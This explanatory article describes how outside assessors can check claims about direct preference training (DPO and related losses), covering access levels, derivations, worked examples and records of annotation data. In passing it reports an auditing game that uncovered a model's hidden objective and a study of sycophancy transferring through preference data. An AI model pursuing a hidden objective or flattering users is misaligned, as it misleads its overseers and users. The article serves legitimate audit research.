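# Auditing direct preference training: what outside assessors can check

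## Preference training and the outside assessor

In direct preference training, a developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, has a person or another AI model mark the better response in each pair, and trains a language model to favour it. Most methods of this kind descend from DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers use such training to make chat models more helpful, honest or safe, and they often publish statements about how they did it. An outside assessor who wants to check those statements has to work from the data, written records and model that the training leaves behind.

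### How a chat model is made

A developer first pretrains a language model on a large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A purely pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, which is Llama 3.1 after further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

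Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample prompts. Preference training comes next, often followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and the training reinforces the attempts that pass. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for the first stage, about a million preference pairs for the second and only about 10,000 prompts for the last.

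Developers run DPO at different points in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI ran supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swiss public project behind Apertus put DPO after reinforcement learning, and gave the smaller of its two models one more stage to bring it into line with a published charter of values. Because the released model carries the effects of every stage, an assessor who wants to see what the preference pairs did needs the model from just before the DPO stage and from just after it. For the best-known commercial systems, even the order of the stages is largely unknown because, as Lambert notes, the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

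### Two routes from the same pairs

In an invented preference pair, a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who has kept the deposit. One response suggests asking in writing for an itemised list of deductions, and adds that the legal deadline depends on where the tenant lives. The other states flatly that every landlord must repay double within fourteen days. The annotator, the person or AI model that decides between them, labels the cautious response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The stored record contains the prompt, the two responses and the label, but usually no reason for the choice. The label would be the same whether the annotator was rewarding accuracy, caution or length.

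The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The reward model learns to score chosen responses above rejected ones, typically under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of one response being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

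DPO uses no reward model and, in its original form, no newly generated responses. It trains on the stored pairs with a single loss (the quantity that training reduces), which falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The change in each response's probability is measured against a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the same objective used in RLHF, so in theory the two methods lead to the same result.

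Direct preference training and training with a reward model leave an assessor with different things to check. A reward model is unusually convenient to examine because it turns a value judgement into a number on demand. Two papers report findings that outsiders could establish from the reward models alone. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) used ten openly available reward models to score every possible one-token answer to value-laden prompts, and found that the models can encode troubling biases towards certain identity groups. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested ten leading reward models on 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about love and friendship higher than those built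 on Llama did, while the Llama-based ones ranked words about success and ability higher. The difference appeared even between reward models trained on identical preference data, so the pretrained model accounted for part of how they scored words.

Direct preference training produces no separate reward model for an assessor to query. How much the assessor loses depends on whether outsiders would have had access to one. A company that uses RLHF can keep its reward model private, in which case outsiders cannot query it either. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe that uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, relies on an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download and query.

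DPO also leaves a rough substitute for a separate reward model. The trained model and the reference model together define an implicit reward, a score based on how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability. Extracting useful information from this score takes work. When Christian and colleagues used the difference between two language models as a reward in this way, the raw scores gave great weight to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, and they had to reweight the scores before they could see a pattern.

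An AI model may also have labelled the preference pairs used in training. Qwen3-235B, an open model, annotated the stored pairs for Apertus 1.5, and Xu and colleagues publish the prompts they gave it. An assessor can give the same annotator new responses and see which ones it favours. The results are evidence about the labels, but they don't show what the language model learned from them.

The original form of DPO has no reward model for an assessor to examine, but it does have a fixed dataset, a reference model and a single loss. Because the dataset exists before training begins, an assessor can in principle read every response the model learned from. With RLHF, this is possible only if someone saved the responses generated during training. Online DPO, a newer variant, lacks this advantage. During training, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge model scores them, and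 the best and worst become the pair used to update the weights.

The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, trained on 245,898 stored pairs and then went through an online stage. The smaller one, with 8 billion, had only the online stage, with twelve fresh responses to each prompt. The project released its stored pairs, but these don't include the pairs that shaped the smaller model. An assessor could read those only if the developer saved them as the run created them. *Rufus-Air* explains that its developers preferred reinforcement learning because it acts on the model's own responses and not on a fixed preference dataset. Developers therefore have a reason to abandon the fixed dataset that makes plain DPO easy to inspect.

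### Outside assessors and their access

An outside assessor is a person or body, independent of the developer, that checks claims about a model or its training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the audited organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. External and third-party auditors both count as outside assessors here, but payment is a reason to examine a finding more closely. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) treats independence as the main issue in who conducts an audit, because a conflict of interest may damage the quality of the information the audit produces.

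An assessor also needs something specific to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that verification is worth little when a company claims only that it "thought about safety" before release, and they want auditors to also measure companies against outside standards.

Access comes in three levels:

- Query access lets the assessor send prompts to the model and study its responses, sometimes along with the probabilities it assigned to them.
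- Weight access means holding the model's parameters, or being able to run arbitrary computations on them. The assessor can then look at internal activity, compute the probability of any response and train the model further.
- Record access covers the training data, logs, code and internal documents.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinctions under the names black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access, with a grey area for partial views of the internals.

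An assessor can have one level of access without the others. Thousands of people hold the weights of open models whose preference data they have never seen, and an investigator reading files in a company's office may have no way to query the model. In Casper and colleagues' table of audit techniques, evaluating the training data requires outside-the-box access, and full white-box access is not enough. Other sources group access to the model with access to information about it. Brundage and colleagues' glossary counts training data as part of white-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three steps in which model access and information increase together. So readers cannot tell from the term "white-box access" alone whether an auditor looked at the preference pairs.

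The value of each level of access depends on the question. Cen and Alur argue for query access as the minimum, partly because evidence from a model's responses is clearly about that model, but they concede that it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the trade-off in simulated audits. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another.

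Their experiments left out training records, though the framework could include them later. The nearest evidence they cite is an auditing game in which a team with weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only query access did not. The successful team had both weights and data, so we can't tell from the game which of the two it needed.

Anyone can have all three levels of access to a fully open model. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the data, intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), code and training logs. Outside evaluators can often only query commercial models, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Much of what researchers know about auditing preference training therefore comes from open models, and it applies to closed models only to the extent that their developers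 grant similar access.

### Four claims to check

A developer can make four separate claims about its preference training. Apertus 1.5 provides an example of each, and because so much of it is public, it also shows where checking gets difficult.

The data claim is that the developer used the data it names. The Apertus project names Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset from the Olmo project, for its DPO stages, but it kept only the prompts and discarded the original responses and labels. *Rufus-Air* did the same with another well-known preference dataset, HH-RLHF, in its reinforcement learning. An assessor who relied only on the dataset names would study labels that neither model was trained on.

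The method claim is that training used the stated loss, reference model, settings and number of passes through the data. This claim can be false even if nobody was dishonest. The Apertus project left the final, charter-based stage out of its larger model because the stage seemed to harm the model's performance in mathematics. After the release, Xu and colleagues traced the harm to a mismatch in the configuration of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between that run and the DPO run before it. Comparing the two runs' configurations could have exposed the mismatch, but even an accurate description of the method would not have.

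The values claim is that the data reflects the qualities the developer professes to want. Xu and colleagues state that DPO was meant to make the models more truthful, helpful and honest, and better at following instructions. For the stored pairs, the AI annotator scored each response from one to five on all four qualities, and the project averaged the scores. A response with 2 for honesty and 5 for everything else therefore averages 4.25 and beats one that scores 4 throughout. In the online stage, the judge scored only helpfulness. The project justifies this on the grounds that the four scores are highly correlated. That is a reasonable shortcut, but for the smaller model, any gain in honesty from DPO depends on that correlation. An assessor would want to look at the cases where the scores diverge.

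The behaviour claim is that the trained model acts as the developer says. Xu and colleagues report that preference alignment raised safety scores by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 5.4 for the larger. Anyone with query access can test the finished model, though the results depend on the prompts they choose. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's output on them without fixing the underlying flaw. To attribute the improvement to preference training, an assessor also needs the checkpoint from before that stage.

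Each claim needs its own evidence. A model can behave well even if its developer misreported the training data, and a model trained on flawless data can still perform poorly on prompts unlike any in the dataset. The table shows which evidence bears on each claim and what access an assessor needs to get it.

| Evidence | What it consists of | Claims it bears on | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset | Prompts, pairs of responses, labels | Data, values | Record |
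| Annotator instructions | Guidelines for people, or prompts and scoring rules for an AI judge | Values | Record |
| Training logs | Settings, loss at each step, data order, pairs made during the run | Data, method | Record |
| Checkpoints | Weights saved before, during and after preference training | Data and method, by repeating parts of the run; behaviour, by comparing stages | Weight, plus records that identify each checkpoint |
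| Final weights | The parameters of the released model | Data, through statistical traces; behaviour, through the preferences the model has learned | Weight |
| Behaviour | Responses to prompts of the assessor's choosing | Behaviour | Query |

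## How direct methods turn comparisons into model weights

An assessor checking a developer's claim about its method needs to know how the training loss uses each preference pair and which settings change the result. DPO is the natural starting point because most later direct methods alter part of its loss.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the older RLHF route and remove the reward model by algebra. The derivation uses these symbols:

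- x is a prompt and y is a response to it. The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response y after the prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. π_ref(y | x) is the same quantity under the reference model.
- r(x, y) is the score of a response.
- β (beta) is a positive constant that the developer sets.
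- σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. All logarithms are natural.

The derivation begins with the Bradley–Terry model, which links scores to choices:

p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine a score's absolute level. In RLHF, the developer fits a reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over the pairs.

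The developer then trains the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average, over the responses that the model itself generates:

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The first term rewards high scores. The average of the logarithm in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as their outputs become less alike. This penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers. A larger β strengthens the penalty.

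This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best model, π_opt, gives each response a probability equal to the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the score, divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible response, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π_opt is best, note that for any model π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π_opt.

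Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model in practice, because there are far too many possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turn the equation round to give the score in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The score is now β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the term with Z(x), and it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π_opt gives the DPO loss for one pair:

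loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio. Because the prompt term has dropped out, implicit rewards can be compared for two responses to the same prompt but not across prompts. This limits their use as evidence of what a model has learned.

### A worked example

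Suppose β is 0.1 and training on the invented landlord pair is partly done. The cautious response, which the annotator chose, has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as probable as it was. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, which multiplied by β gives a margin of 0.5. The modelled probability that the annotator prefers the cautious response is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474. At the start of training, when the trained model and the reference model were identical, the margin was 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was about 0.693.

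Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The size of the update depends on the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred, which was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.38. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

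Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would produce the same loss, even though both responses would have become less probable. This is called likelihood displacement, and it affects which responses the model produces instead. An assessor who has only the logged loss cannot tell these cases apart, so it is worth asking for separate logs for the chosen and rejected responses.

The loss is also hard to interpret without knowing β. In the example, the modelled preference is a modest 62%, even though the odds of the model producing the chosen response over the rejected one have risen about 148-fold. If β were 0.5, the same weights would imply a preference of 92% and a loss of 0.079. Rafailov and colleagues tried β values from 0.05 to 5 in a single experiment.

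The reference model is usually the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning, ideally the one that wrote the responses. When Rafailov and colleagues used a public dialogue dataset whose responses came from an unknown model, they had to make a reference by fine-tuning another model on the chosen responses. An assessor who picks the wrong checkpoint as the reference will compute the wrong log-ratios, even with the right final weights.

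### When DPO and RLHF give different results

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the equivalence of DPO and RLHF doesn't depend on annotators following the Bradley–Terry model. If RLHF fits its reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, both methods have the same optimum even when real preferences break the assumption, so both have the same resulting errors. The equivalence does require that a best-fitting reward with finite scores exists and that the language model is flexible enough to represent the exact solution. Real training can violate both conditions.

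#### Too few labels

When there are few labels, one response may beat another every time, and the Bradley–Terry model can match that only with an infinite difference in score. The exact solution then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer has any effect.

This can happen even when preferences are uncertain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer 80% of the time, where a handful of labels may all agree. Three independent labels will agree about half the time, and the common format of one label per pair leaves no room for disagreement. A reward model in RLHF usually underfits such data, which happens to restrain the language model as well. DPO has no reward model, so the developer has to limit training in other ways, such as stopping early. The number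 of passes through the data is therefore an important part of any description of a DPO run.

Theory also suggests that DPO may need a lot of data. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, cite a guarantee for DPO in which the bound on the error grows exponentially with the range of the true scores. If the largest score doubles from 1 to 2 and everything else stays fixed, guaranteeing the same error takes roughly 220 times as many comparisons. This is only an upper bound, so real runs may do much better. Viano and colleagues also point out that a preference between two responses does not show whether both were good, both were bad, or only one was good. They propose training on the annotator's ratings as well, which is a reason for developers to keep any ratings they collect.

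#### A model that cannot fit the preferences

The requirement that the model be flexible enough is harder to check. Viano and colleagues call it standard and note that even the derivation of the DPO loss needs it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what happens when it fails. An estimator is misspecified when the right answer is not among the candidates it can choose from. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and response, so it cannot set every probability independently. DPO then finds the best fit to the comparisons among the implicit rewards the model can express, and that fit depends on which pairs of responses appear most often in the data.

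Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true scores of 1, 2 and 0, so B is the best. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. At the start, θ is 0 and each response has a probability of one third. Suppose most of the comparisons are between A and C. A usually wins these, so training raises θ, and B becomes less likely even though no annotator marked it down unfairly. At θ = 0.5, B's probability has fallen from 33% to 19%, and the average true score of the model's responses has dropped from 1 to 0.88. If most comparisons had been between A and B, training would have lowered θ and made B more likely.

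Every label in this example agrees with the true scores, and the supply of data is unlimited. RLHF with an accurately learned reward would have raised the average score. The problem comes from how often each kind of pair occurs, so an assessor who checked only whether the labels were correct would miss it.

A model with one parameter is far simpler than a language model with billions, and the analysis applies when β is large enough to keep the model near its starting point. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a corrected method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each response in the data. They trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured how often the models ranked chosen responses above rejected ones in RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 14% over the starting model with DPO and by 32% with AuxDPO. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B,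 DPO reduced accuracy by 8% while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. These results fit the theory, but they do not prove that misspecification caused DPO's weaker scores.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) also show, in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, that DPO changes the model even on prompts where the reference already matched people's preferences perfectly. The DPO loss depends on the trained model only through the gap between log-ratios, which is zero when the model equals the reference. For almost any set of labels, moving the gap away from zero lowers the loss. Under mild assumptions, they prove that if DPO improves the model on prompts where the reference was weak, it must make the model worse on prompts where the reference was ideal. A developer who reports only an average improvement may be hiding such declines, perhaps unknowingly.

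#### Preferences that no scores can fit

A bigger model would help with the problem that Gopalan and colleagues describe, but not if no set of scores fits the preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes from each other and from the error due to limited data. The paper's test uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a response's chance of winning a comparison to its chance of losing. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the difference in scores, so for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A must add up to zero.

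Suppose that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, so the log-odds are about 1 in each case. Bradley–Terry adds these log-odds, so A must beat C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If A beats C only 73% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, even though the preferences still give the order A, B, C. Cycles, in which C usually beats A, violate the addition rule more severely. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. Disagreement between annotators can also break the assumption that each response has a single score.

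Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over random triples and call the result triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds. A larger model can reduce error from limited capacity, and more data can reduce sampling error, but neither removes the error due to triangle-curl. To estimate triangle-curl, an assessor would need repeated labels on all three pairs from a set of three responses. A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt has no such sets, so the assessor cannot test whether Bradley–Terry holds from the data alone.

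### Other direct losses

#### IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to keep the penalty effective when preferences are nearly certain. They replace the Bradley–Terry score with the response's average chance of beating another response. That chance cannot exceed 1, so it cannot overwhelm the penalty. After some algebra, the loss for a pair is:

loss = ( gap − 1 / (2τ) )²

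Here the gap is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, as in DPO, and τ (tau) takes the place of β. Unlike DPO, IPO sets a fixed target for the gap. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the landlord pair, whose gap is 5, has an IPO loss of zero. If the gap grew to 8, the IPO loss would rise to 9 and training would shrink the gap. Under DPO, the loss would fall to 0.371 and training would keep widening the gap.

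When two responses start with equal probability and one is always preferred, DPO raises the preferred response's probability to 100% for any β. IPO raises it to 62% when τ is 1 and to 99% when τ is 0.1, so τ still controls how far the model moves from its starting probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in small simulations with three or four possible responses, and left tests on language models to later work.

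The fixed target also has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is a constant margin added to the reference model's preference. If the reference model favoured the rejected response by 6 in log-probability and the margin is 5, a model with zero loss still finds the rejected response more likely. IPO also constrains the model only on the responses in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the data leaves out some responses, a model can minimise the IPO loss and still be arbitrarily far from the reference.

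#### KTO

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) does not need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, such as answers with a thumbs up or down. The name comes from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The loss is:

- λ_D · [1 − σ( β (log-ratio − z) )] for a desirable response
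- λ_U · [1 − σ( β (z − log-ratio) )] for an undesirable one

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. The reference point, z, is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model. With both weights at 1, β at 0.1 and z at 0, a desirable response with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.45. Raising the probability of everything at once does not help, because z rises too.

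Calculating z exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it from a microbatch, the set of examples that the computer processes together. It matches each prompt with another prompt's response, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The loss on one example therefore depends on the others in its microbatch. To repeat a KTO run, an assessor needs the examples, their order, and the microbatch size.

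KTO's loss weights can hide a large imbalance in the training data. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples and compensated by raising λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, to 13.33. The resulting model still outperformed its DPO counterpart. They also turned ordinary preference pairs into KTO data by treating every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. This conversion labels the better of two bad answers as desirable, so an assessor should find out whether the labels were originally comparisons.

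KTO gives very little weight to examples whose log-ratios are far from the reference point. This protects the model from mislabelled data, but it can also mean that the model never learns from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

#### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage with no reference model. They had noticed that when they fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone, the rejected responses became more likely as well. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) adds a penalty to counter this:

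loss = −log P(y⁺) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ] )

P is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which keeps long responses from losing merely because they are long, and the odds are P / (1 − P). The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating the chosen response. If P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the first term is 0.693 and the second is 0.511 before it is multiplied by λ. Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models. At 0.1, the comparison contributes 0.051 of a total loss of 0.744.

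ORPO therefore leaves no checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. An assessor can compare the finished model with the one before ORPO, but the difference includes everything the model learned by imitation. To isolate the effect of the comparisons, someone would have to repeat the run with λ set to zero.

#### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, start from a mismatch in DPO. Training compares responses by how much their probabilities have changed, but a model in use generates text according to the probabilities themselves. After DPO, only about half of the chosen responses in their training data had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected ones. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) compares these averages directly:

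loss = −log σ( β · [ average log-probability of y⁺ − average log-probability of y⁻ ] − γ )

The constant γ (gamma) is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected response's score. With averages of −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.2 for the rejected one, a β of 2 and a γ of 0.5, the number inside σ is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5, which would be very high for DPO, so assessors need to know which loss the developer used to interpret a reported β.

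SimPO has no reference model and no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the model stayed fairly close anyway, which they attribute partly to a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and varied data. Training still begins from a checkpoint, and an assessor needs that checkpoint to measure the change, just as with DPO.

#### Comparing the results

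The published comparisons do not establish a best method. Meng and colleagues tested all five on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 prompts with a baseline model's. For models trained from the base version of Mistral 7B, the win rates after a correction for length were 21.5% for SimPO, 15.1% for DPO, 14.7% for ORPO, 13.1% for KTO and 11.8% for IPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a different Mistral-based model on the same preference dataset and tested it on school mathematics problems, where KTO scored 53.5%, DPO 40.0% and ORPO 36.5%. Each group's own method came first. Since the order changes with the task, an assessor cannot infer much about a model's quality from the loss used to train it.

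### What each method leaves for an assessor

The table lists what an assessor would need to request. For every method, the developer would also need to disclose the starting checkpoint, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found performance more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and their default learning rate for KTO is ten times the usual rate for DPO on a model of the same size.

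| Method | Form of data | Reference model needed? | Further settings to disclose | Artefacts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | β; which checkpoint is the reference | Pairs; reference and final weights; logs of both log-ratios, if saved |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Yes | τ; which checkpoint is the reference | As for DPO, plus a known target for the gap in each pair |
| KTO | Single responses marked desirable or undesirable | Yes, in the standard form | β; λ_D and λ_U; microbatch size; any conversion from pairs | Labelled responses; reference and final weights; data order, if saved |
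| ORPO | Preference pairs | No | λ | Pairs; starting and final weights, with no checkpoint between imitation and preference training |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | β; γ | Pairs; starting and final weights; logs of average log-probabilities, if saved |

### Where developers use direct training today

Among recent models with detailed public reports, Olmo 3 (2025) was trained with DPO before reinforcement learning, Apertus 1.5 (2026) with DPO after it, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) without DPO. Outsiders can use the intermediate checkpoints that some developers release. For example, the Allen Institute for AI published the Tülu 3 checkpoint from before DPO, and Viano and colleagues used it as the reference model in their experiments.

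A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing how it was trained. Meng and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct but could not determine whether it had undergone only supervised fine-tuning or a full course of preference training, because Meta had not disclosed the procedure.

The developers of the most capable closed models disclose too little for outsiders to establish which models had direct preference training, or with what loss and settings. Querying a model is unlikely to show whether its developer used DPO or RLHF, because under ideal conditions both methods produce the same model.

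## Records of how the preference data was made

Even if a developer publishes its loss function and every training setting, an assessor may still not know what "chosen" and "rejected" meant. To learn how the pairs were produced and labeled, the assessor needs the records the developer kept while making the dataset.

### Prompts and responses

A preference dataset should record the source of each prompt. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a prompt came from a real user, an annotator or another model, or which kinds of prompt a later filter removed. In Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the OLMo 3 preference dataset, each prompt's identifier encodes its source. Xu and colleagues could therefore see, when they reused these prompts for Apertus 1.5, that their filters had removed 12 to 19% of the prompts from two sources of precise instructions, but at most 5% from most other sources.

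The record should name the model that wrote each response and give the sampling settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and top-p rules out the least likely tokens. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of models, lists four responses per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. Xu and colleagues used the same temperature for all 24 of their response models but left top-p at each model's default, so anyone repeating the step also needs those models' configuration files.

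Some questions can be answered only if the records show which model wrote each response. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied whether a tendency to give in to users passes from the models that write the responses to the model that trains on them. For OLMo 3, they could weight each response model's tendency by the number of responses it had supplied. They could not do this for Tülu 3 because its data does not specify which model wrote each response.

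In about half of the OLMo 3 pairs, the labels depend on which model wrote each response. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response in these 125,000 pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. No annotator compared the two. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the difference in quality within such a pair matters more than the quality of either response. Without a record of which model wrote each response, an assessor could easily mistake these labels for judgements of individual responses.

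### Annotators and their instructions

The developer should record how it recruited and tested human annotators, where they live, and what it paid them. Otherwise an assessor can't tell whose preferences the data represents, or whether annotators had a reason to rush. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives these details for its Community Alignment dataset. The 3,603 annotators lived in five countries and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Half of them made 67 comparisons or fewer.

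The name of the vendor that managed the annotators can also matter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for which two vendors supplied the annotators. Those from Scale AI tended to call one response clearly better, while those from Translated, who judged the multilingual prompts, gave more verdicts close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. Their records suggest that the vendor made the difference, because Scale AI's annotators judged coding prompts from the same older collection and still tended to call one response clearly better. However, coding prompts could be harder for other reasons.

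The annotators' instructions define what a preference label means. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that in the project behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators who were trying to provoke bad behaviour had to pick the *more* harmful of two responses, so their votes mean the opposite of votes for the more helpful response.

Instructions also change during a project, and not all of them are in the official document. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that the researchers working on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Chalkidis notes that the guidelines evolved throughout the project and that OpenAI published the final version. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone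 with only the evaluation instructions would therefore get the priorities of the training data wrong.

In an invented example, a developer buys 20,000 comparisons on questions like the one about the landlord, each between a cautious answer and a confident one. For the first 8,000, the instructions favour direct answers, and the cautious answer wins 20% of the time. The developer then notices false legal claims in some winning answers and rewrites the instructions to favour answers that state what depends on location. In the other 12,000 comparisons, the cautious answer wins 80% of the time. Someone merges the batches without recording which version of the instructions applied to each pair.

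Cautious answers now win 56% of the comparisons (0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 80%). To an assessor, this would look like an almost even split of opinion, with no sign that the instructions had changed. The model also learns a weaker preference for caution from the merged data. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds in favour of caution are 1.39 with the new instructions alone and 0.24 after the merger. If every pair had a version number, the developer could drop or relabel the first batch, and an assessor could check whether it had done so.

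Delivery dates can partly make up for missing records of which version of the instructions applied to each pair. An assessor can work out the version if the pairs keep their dates and the developer logged the day the instructions changed. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a typical contract in which the vendor delivers a batch every week for about six weeks, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the late ones.

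### Votes, filters and the final mixture

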